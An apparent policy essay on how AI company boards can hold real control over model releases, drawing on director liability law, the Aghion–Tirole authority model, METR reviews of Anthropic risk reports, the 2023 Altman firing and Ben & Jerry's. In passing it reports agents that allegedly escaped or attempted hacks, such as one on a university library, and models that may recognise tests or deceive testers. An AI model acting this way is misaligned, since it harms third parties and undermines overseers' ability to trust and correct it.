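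Directors would have less excuse if it happened again. A complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups (2026) alleges that agents other than OpenAI's have also acted this way. It cites reports that several developers were investigating thousands of attacks and similar events, including an attempt to hack a university library. Directors at these companies now know, or could easily learn, what can go wrong.

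An AI company's directors would not automatically be liable for the next incident. Boeing's directors had clear warning from the two crashes, but they avoided liability for the 2024 accident because the board had since built a serious safety system. An AI company's directors could protect themselves similarly by requiring reports on escaped agents, asking what management was doing about them and following up.

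OpenAI's directors are also bound by the charter's mission-only rule for safety decisions, which Not For Private Gain calls the most important of the 20 concessions that state officials obtained. A director who knowingly approved an unsafe release to increase revenue would be defying the charter, and a court might well call that bad faith. The motive would be difficult to prove because directors would rarely put it in writing.

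### Does the fear of liability discourage boards?

A cautious lawyer might advise directors not to accept a veto, because a veto they didn't use could become evidence against them. This concern has some merit, since plaintiffs search board papers for warnings. The 95 pages in the second Boeing case came from reports that a less attentive board would never have requested.

But the outcomes of the cases make the argument look weak. Courts let claims proceed against the boards of Blue Bell and of Boeing before the crashes, which had asked for too little information. The court dismissed the claims against Boeing's later board, which had asked for a great deal. A well-run approval right would also do the two things that Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises directors to do, which are to assign responsibility for critical risks and to record how they dealt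 with them.

Directors also rarely pay these claims themselves. Meta's directors faced the first *Caremark* claims to reach trial, over the company's handling of users' data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The stockholders originally sought at least $7 billion but settled for $190 million after one day of testimony. Insurers will pay the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

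Directors' insurance could come to cover less. The D&O Diary reports that several insurers have developed exclusions for AI claims, though strong competition makes them hard to impose now. If insurers eventually refused to cover decisions about AI releases, good candidates might refuse to join a safety committee. Even with insurance, a director can spend years dealing with lawyers and see private emails quoted in the news.

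Fear of liability is a better reason to refuse a badly designed right over releases than to refuse all such rights. A director who gets a mass of test results just before a deadline formally knows the results but has no real chance to act on them. A director who has two weeks to review them, a technical adviser and a secretary to record the discussion would probably be safer from liability than one who learned about launches from the news.

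### Who can bring a claim?

The company can sue its directors, and a stockholder can sue on its behalf. The stockholder must normally have owned shares when the alleged wrong happened, so someone who first bought Anthropic stock in the November 2026 offering couldn't sue over a release the month before. Any damages usually go to the company, and the directors' insurers often pay them (Stempel, 2023, *Lawsuit Accuses Zuckerberg, Meta of Failing to Address Sex Trafficking, Child Exploitation*).

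Directors' exposure to stockholder suits also depends on where the company is incorporated. Some investors have urged OpenAI and Anthropic to stay in Delaware because its law protects stockholders' access to the courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns the developer formerly called xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas. Texas lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its shares, that stockholders must own before they can sue on its behalf. A 3% minimum would prevent nearly everyone except large funds and founders from suing.

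The members of OpenAI's safety committee are unusually hard to sue because they serve on it as directors of the nonprofit Foundation, which has no stockholders. State attorneys general can still enforce the Foundation's duties, and members who also sit on the for-profit company's board could face a stockholder's suit over what they did there.

People injured by a model can't sue directors for breaching the oversight duty, because directors owe it to the company and its stockholders. The families of the people killed in the 737 MAX crashes had to bring different claims. Delaware courts have also resisted expanding the duty to cover harm to others. Corporate Board Member's *Dismissal Of Meta Shareholder Lawsuit May Spark Debate* describes how Vice Chancellor Laster rejected a claim that Meta's directors should have considered the damage its products did to stockholders' other investments. Outsiders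 also can't enforce the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors.

An injured person can sue the developer under ordinary injury or consumer law, and can sue a director who personally took part in the wrongdoing. Outsiders can also try to stop a company before anyone else is hurt. In November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other plaintiffs sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's unfair competition law. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs did not sue any individual directors.

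## When does a formal right give real control?

The threat of a lawsuit may persuade directors to read a safety report, but it doesn't help them judge whether the report is right. If they can't tell, they will probably follow management's recommendation, so management will in practice decide which models the company releases. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, an economics paper by Aghion and Tirole (1997), distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. It explains why people with the right to decide often leave the decision to someone else.

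### Why superiors follow subordinates

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first, neither knows which projects are good. The superior would gain *B* from her favorite project, and the subordinate would gain *b* from his, perhaps because it helps his career. If his favorite goes ahead, she gains α*B* on average, where α is at most 1 and is higher the more closely his interests match hers.

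Both can investigate, at a cost. She learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and he does with probability *e*. If she learns, she chooses her own favorite and can ignore his proposal. If only he learns, he proposes his favorite, and she accepts it because she could easily pick something worse. If neither learns anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − her cost of investigating.

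A principal has real authority only when she knows what the options are worth. When she accepts an agent's proposal without knowing its worth, the agent has real authority and she has only the formal right.

If she investigates more, he investigates less, because his work gets him his favorite project only when she doesn't know enough to overrule him. As an invented example, suppose *B* is 1 and his chance of learning the facts is 1 − *E*. The payoffs below leave out her cost of investigating.

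| How often she is informed | How often he is informed | Her payoff if α is 0.5 | Her payoff if α is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Always | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.73 |

When an overseer's interests match only loosely with those of the person she oversees, she gains by checking. When their interests match closely, checking 20% or 60% of the time leaves her worse off than never checking, because she loses more from his reduced effort than she gains in control.

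### A board reading a safety report

Boards and managers were among Aghion and Tirole's examples. Suppose managers report to the board that a new AI model's risk is low and recommend a launch. Under Aghion and Tirole's theory, directors who can't check that finding will approve the launch, so the managers will have real authority over it.

In the basic model, the superior accepts an unchecked proposal because she expects even an imperfect project to be better than none, but directors who see a small chance of catastrophe from a release might prefer no launch at all. Aghion and Tirole noted that when one of the likely projects would harm the superior, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate rules that project out. This works only with "hard" information, which she can verify, and not with his assurances. A board that knows little can therefore still use an approval right well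 if managers can give it evidence that it can check, whereas a board with only a veto might know too little to object, and the release would go ahead.

A board may hear less from managers when its decision could hurt them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can share early information that makes his superior's own investigation easier. If she stays uninformed, she accepts his proposal, so he gets his favorite project whenever he has learned the facts himself. He therefore helps her only if β, the probability that her favorite project is also his, is greater than *e*, the probability that he learns the facts. A manager who would lose a bonus and a year's work if the board postponed a launch has a low β and a good reason to keep quiet. A company could reduce this problem by not tying bonuses to launch dates.

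It is less clear that overruling safety staff would make them investigate less. Aghion and Tirole contrasted their model with ordinary monitoring, in which everyone knows beforehand what counts as misconduct and closer checking improves behavior. Checking whether staff ran the required tests is ordinary monitoring. But staff must also look for dangers that nobody has listed, and they might put less effort into this if directors routinely ignored their judgment. A superior can limit this loss of effort by building a reputation for intervening only in matters important to her.

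Urgency also moves real authority to subordinates. The sooner a rival product will make a project obsolete, the less time the superior should spend investigating it, so she is more likely to accept the proposal as it stands. AI developers often replace their models within months. Aghion and Tirole observed that directors who get involved only once the annual report is finished usually have to approve it, and the same would probably happen with a safety report that arrived shortly before a launch.

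A right to reverse a decision has a similar weakness. If stopping a project causes losses, the superior stops it only when letting it continue would cause her larger ones. A board might therefore leave a popular model online after finding a moderate fault, although it would have refused the launch had it known about the fault beforehand.

### How often boards disagree with management

Board minutes suggest that directors seldom overrule a chief executive. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, studied confidential minutes from companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. They count eleven companies, while NBER's summary of their working paper, also titled *What Do Boards Really Do?*, counts nine. The summary describes a year of minutes per company from 2007 to 2009, covering 155 board meetings, 247 committee meetings and 2,459 items.

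In the working paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach reported that boards disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time. The boards asked for more information or an update on 8% of the issues they discussed and took initiative on 8.1%. About two-thirds of the issues concerned supervision of management. On 99% of issues, the directors had only one option to consider.

The directors were more active than the 3.3% figure suggests. They did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings, which is possible because a meeting covered about six items on average. The 3.3% figure may also understate their influence. Aghion and Tirole warned that counting how often superiors overrule subordinates misses the proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. If a chief executive drops a doubtful model before the board sees it, the minutes will not record a disagreement.

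A board's veto can affect releases without being used, because management may drop or change launches it expects the board to reject. But the minutes of that board would look much like those of a board that approves whatever it receives. An AI company's directors could tell the difference by asking which launches management dropped or changed before the meeting, and why. They could also ask for a second option each time, such as a release to a few chosen customers, with the evidence for both.

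These were mostly decisions about Israeli state-controlled companies before 2010, so the rates may not carry over to AI developers. Directors may defer even more when the question is whether a model could deceive its testers, because few of them can judge the answer without help.

### What a board can't learn from management's report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long, so a director reading at two minutes a page would need more than six hours to finish it. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. Several concern things the company has not observed, such as the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

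Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these arguments for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had about as much information as a director who reads only management's paper, but far more expertise than most directors.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

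The reason for the low risk matters to a board. If current models are safe mainly because they can't do much damage, that protection will disappear as models become more capable. Directors who know only that the risk is low might expect the same safeguards to protect the public from the next model.

METR had found a similar problem in Anthropic's February report, which argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

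An expert who sees only management's argument can find gaps in it but may not be able to tell how dangerous the model is. METR could say more in November because it had better access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but this time it could also estimate, as described earlier, how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

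Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Outside access can also reveal problems that managers have missed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its misuse classifiers. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so directors could not have learned of it just by questioning managers.

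Independent reviews take time. Anthropic published the report on August 14, and METR's review of the misalignment section appeared 67 days later. By then, the report's description of the models was 97 days old. A board with two weeks to approve a launch could not have waited for such a review, so reviewers would have to start while the company was still training the model.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

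Directors can also reach a decision and then fail to make it hold. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the for-profit company. Microsoft owned 49% of the company and had committed up to $13 billion, but had no right to overrule the directors. The six directors were CEO Sam Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley.

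On Friday, November 17, the directors other than Brockman told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and removing him from the board. Brockman resigned in protest. The directors named Mira Murati interim chief executive. Their statement said that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think the directors acted at least partly out of concern that he was selling products too hastily and not telling them enough. For example, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without their knowledge.

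Microsoft, which had only a few minutes' warning, pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors led by Thrive Capital. Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that they stood by their decision.

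Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there. On Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman was back the next day. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman later rejoined the board.

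The directors lost because nearly all the people who could run the company were ready to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed superior always gets her way. A real board also needs enough people willing to carry out its decision, and staff with valuable shares may have as much reason to resist as investors do.

The episode is weaker evidence against a veto over releases than it may appear, because the directors were not trying to stop a particular launch. An order to postpone one model for three weeks would have given employees much less reason to resign, and Kolter testified in 2026 that OpenAI's management had accepted such delays. But the directors in 2023 believed they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, and a short delay would not have made him more candid. They might have started by requiring safety staff to report to them directly,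 or by hiring their own advisers, although Altman could have resisted that too.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors also had a mission that could conflict with profit. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board responsible for the brand's integrity and social mission. Nine directors elected one another and their successors, and Unilever chose the other two. The board could block uses of the trademark that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

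For two decades, Unilever and the board settled their disputes privately. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, when it expired at the end of 2022. The board wanted to stop sales in territory that Israel has controlled since 1967, including the West Bank. Zinger had kept selling there because Israeli law did not let him refuse customers because of their location. The chief executive also used the announcement to say that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to those words, but the employees who ran the website worked for the chief executive, so he could publish them anyway.

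At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone had $111 million in Unilever shares. The company quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it had also just published disappointing results. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

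The independent directors sued Unilever to stop the transfer. They settled in December 2022 for concessions that included $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, but Zinger kept his rights. Three years later, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

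Fried and Reiter argue that the decision on Israel went beyond the board's powers. The company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainable farming and philanthropy, and its charter called that mission nonpartisan. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the paper's disputes, which is a reason for some caution. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law journal article, instead blames a structure that left the subsidiary exposed to an unchecked parent company.

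Both explanations may be right. The directors chose an issue on which their authority was doubtful, and Unilever controlled the staff, money and assets they needed to enforce their decision. An AI safety board would have the same difficulty if management could respond to a refusal by transferring the model to a partner free to launch it.

### Should investors be able to remove the directors?

Fried and Reiter call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians" because they can override investors and choose their own successors. Critics usually expect them to do too little, since the company needs investors' money and its staff want their shares to rise in value. Fried and Reiter argue that these directors may also do too much, because investors can't replace them and the company can't reward them for success when a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure.

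The result may be what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", where directors harm investors and also defeat their own mission. The board of Ben & Jerry's wanted to end Zinger's sales, but he ended up with stronger rights than before. At OpenAI, Altman regained his job, and most of the directors who had opposed him left. Some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI.

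Fried and Reiter prefer an arrangement like Anthropic's, in which a supermajority of stockholders can remove the guardians. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that this power makes the arrangement workable. He expects trustees who fear removal to influence the company but back off when investors strongly object. The Ben & Jerry's case supports his concern, since Unilever had no simple way to replace the Ben & Jerry's board, which was causing it heavy losses over a disputed reading of the brand's mission.

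But investors' power to remove directors also weakens the check on management when it matters most. Investors would hardly organize a vote over a two-week delay to a minor update, but they would have much more reason to if the directors blocked the company's most valuable model, which might also be its most dangerous. Directors who expected to lose such a vote could give way before anyone called it. Gioino raises this possibility, and Fried and Reiter themselves accept that the power makes guardians more likely to do too little. At Anthropic, outside investors would now probably also need the founders' support to remove directors.

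The evidence that guardians do too much is also thin. Fried and Reiter found only three companies with this structure, and Anthropic's has not had a public test. The two failures attracted attention because the disputes became public, while the agreements that Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board reached in private over 20 years are much harder to count. No one can know whether OpenAI would be safer today if its board had not fired Altman. A month after the crisis, the company published a policy that let directors reverse release decisions, though it might have done so without the crisis.

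Fried and Reiter also argue that if only one or two companies have guardians, even ones with good judgment, other companies will take the profitable opportunities those guardians refuse. This seriously limits what any one board can achieve. The argument is less persuasive when a board blocks a model that is well ahead of its competitors, because even a few months' delay might give others time to prepare.

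A company could let investors vote to remove safety directors but delay the removal by, say, six months, with the directors keeping their powers until then. Investors could eventually replace directors who pursued a private cause, but not in time to push through a launch those directors had blocked. Six months of refusals could be extremely expensive, so the company would also need to limit the directors' powers to risks of severe harm.

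### What real control requires

To control a release, a board must form its own opinion of the model and then enforce its decision. Independent information, time and expertise help it form the opinion. Having a moderate response available and being protected from removal help it enforce the decision.

| Condition | What is likely to happen without it | One way to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Directors learn only of the dangers that managers have found and reported | Outside evaluators who report to the board and whose findings management can't change |
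| Time | Directors accept the recommendation because the launch date has arrived | Reviews that begin during training |
| Expertise | Directors can't tell a strong safety argument from a weak one | Technical staff whom the board hires and can dismiss |
| A response short of dismissing the chief executive | Directors must give in or risk breaking up the company | Power to delay a launch, limit its users or require another test |
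| Protection from removal | Directors back down over the most valuable models | Fixed terms, or removal that takes effect after a delay |

OpenAI's directors were legally secure in 2023 and could have ordered something milder than a dismissal. They mainly lacked information they could trust. The board of Ben & Jerry's knew what it wanted and had plenty of time, but Unilever could undo its decision and the next owner could remove its members.

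Outside evaluators can supply much of the information and expertise a board needs, but the directors still have to decide how much risk to accept. METR, for example, could agree that a risk was low but find the case for that conclusion inadequate. Some directors would approve a launch on that basis, while others would refuse until management produced better evidence.

Regular use of moderate powers may also make a later refusal easier to sustain. If a committee sometimes asks for another week of tests, employees and investors learn to expect and plan for delays. Many of OpenAI's employees may have first noticed their board's power when it dismissed their chief executive, and they then had to choose a side within days.
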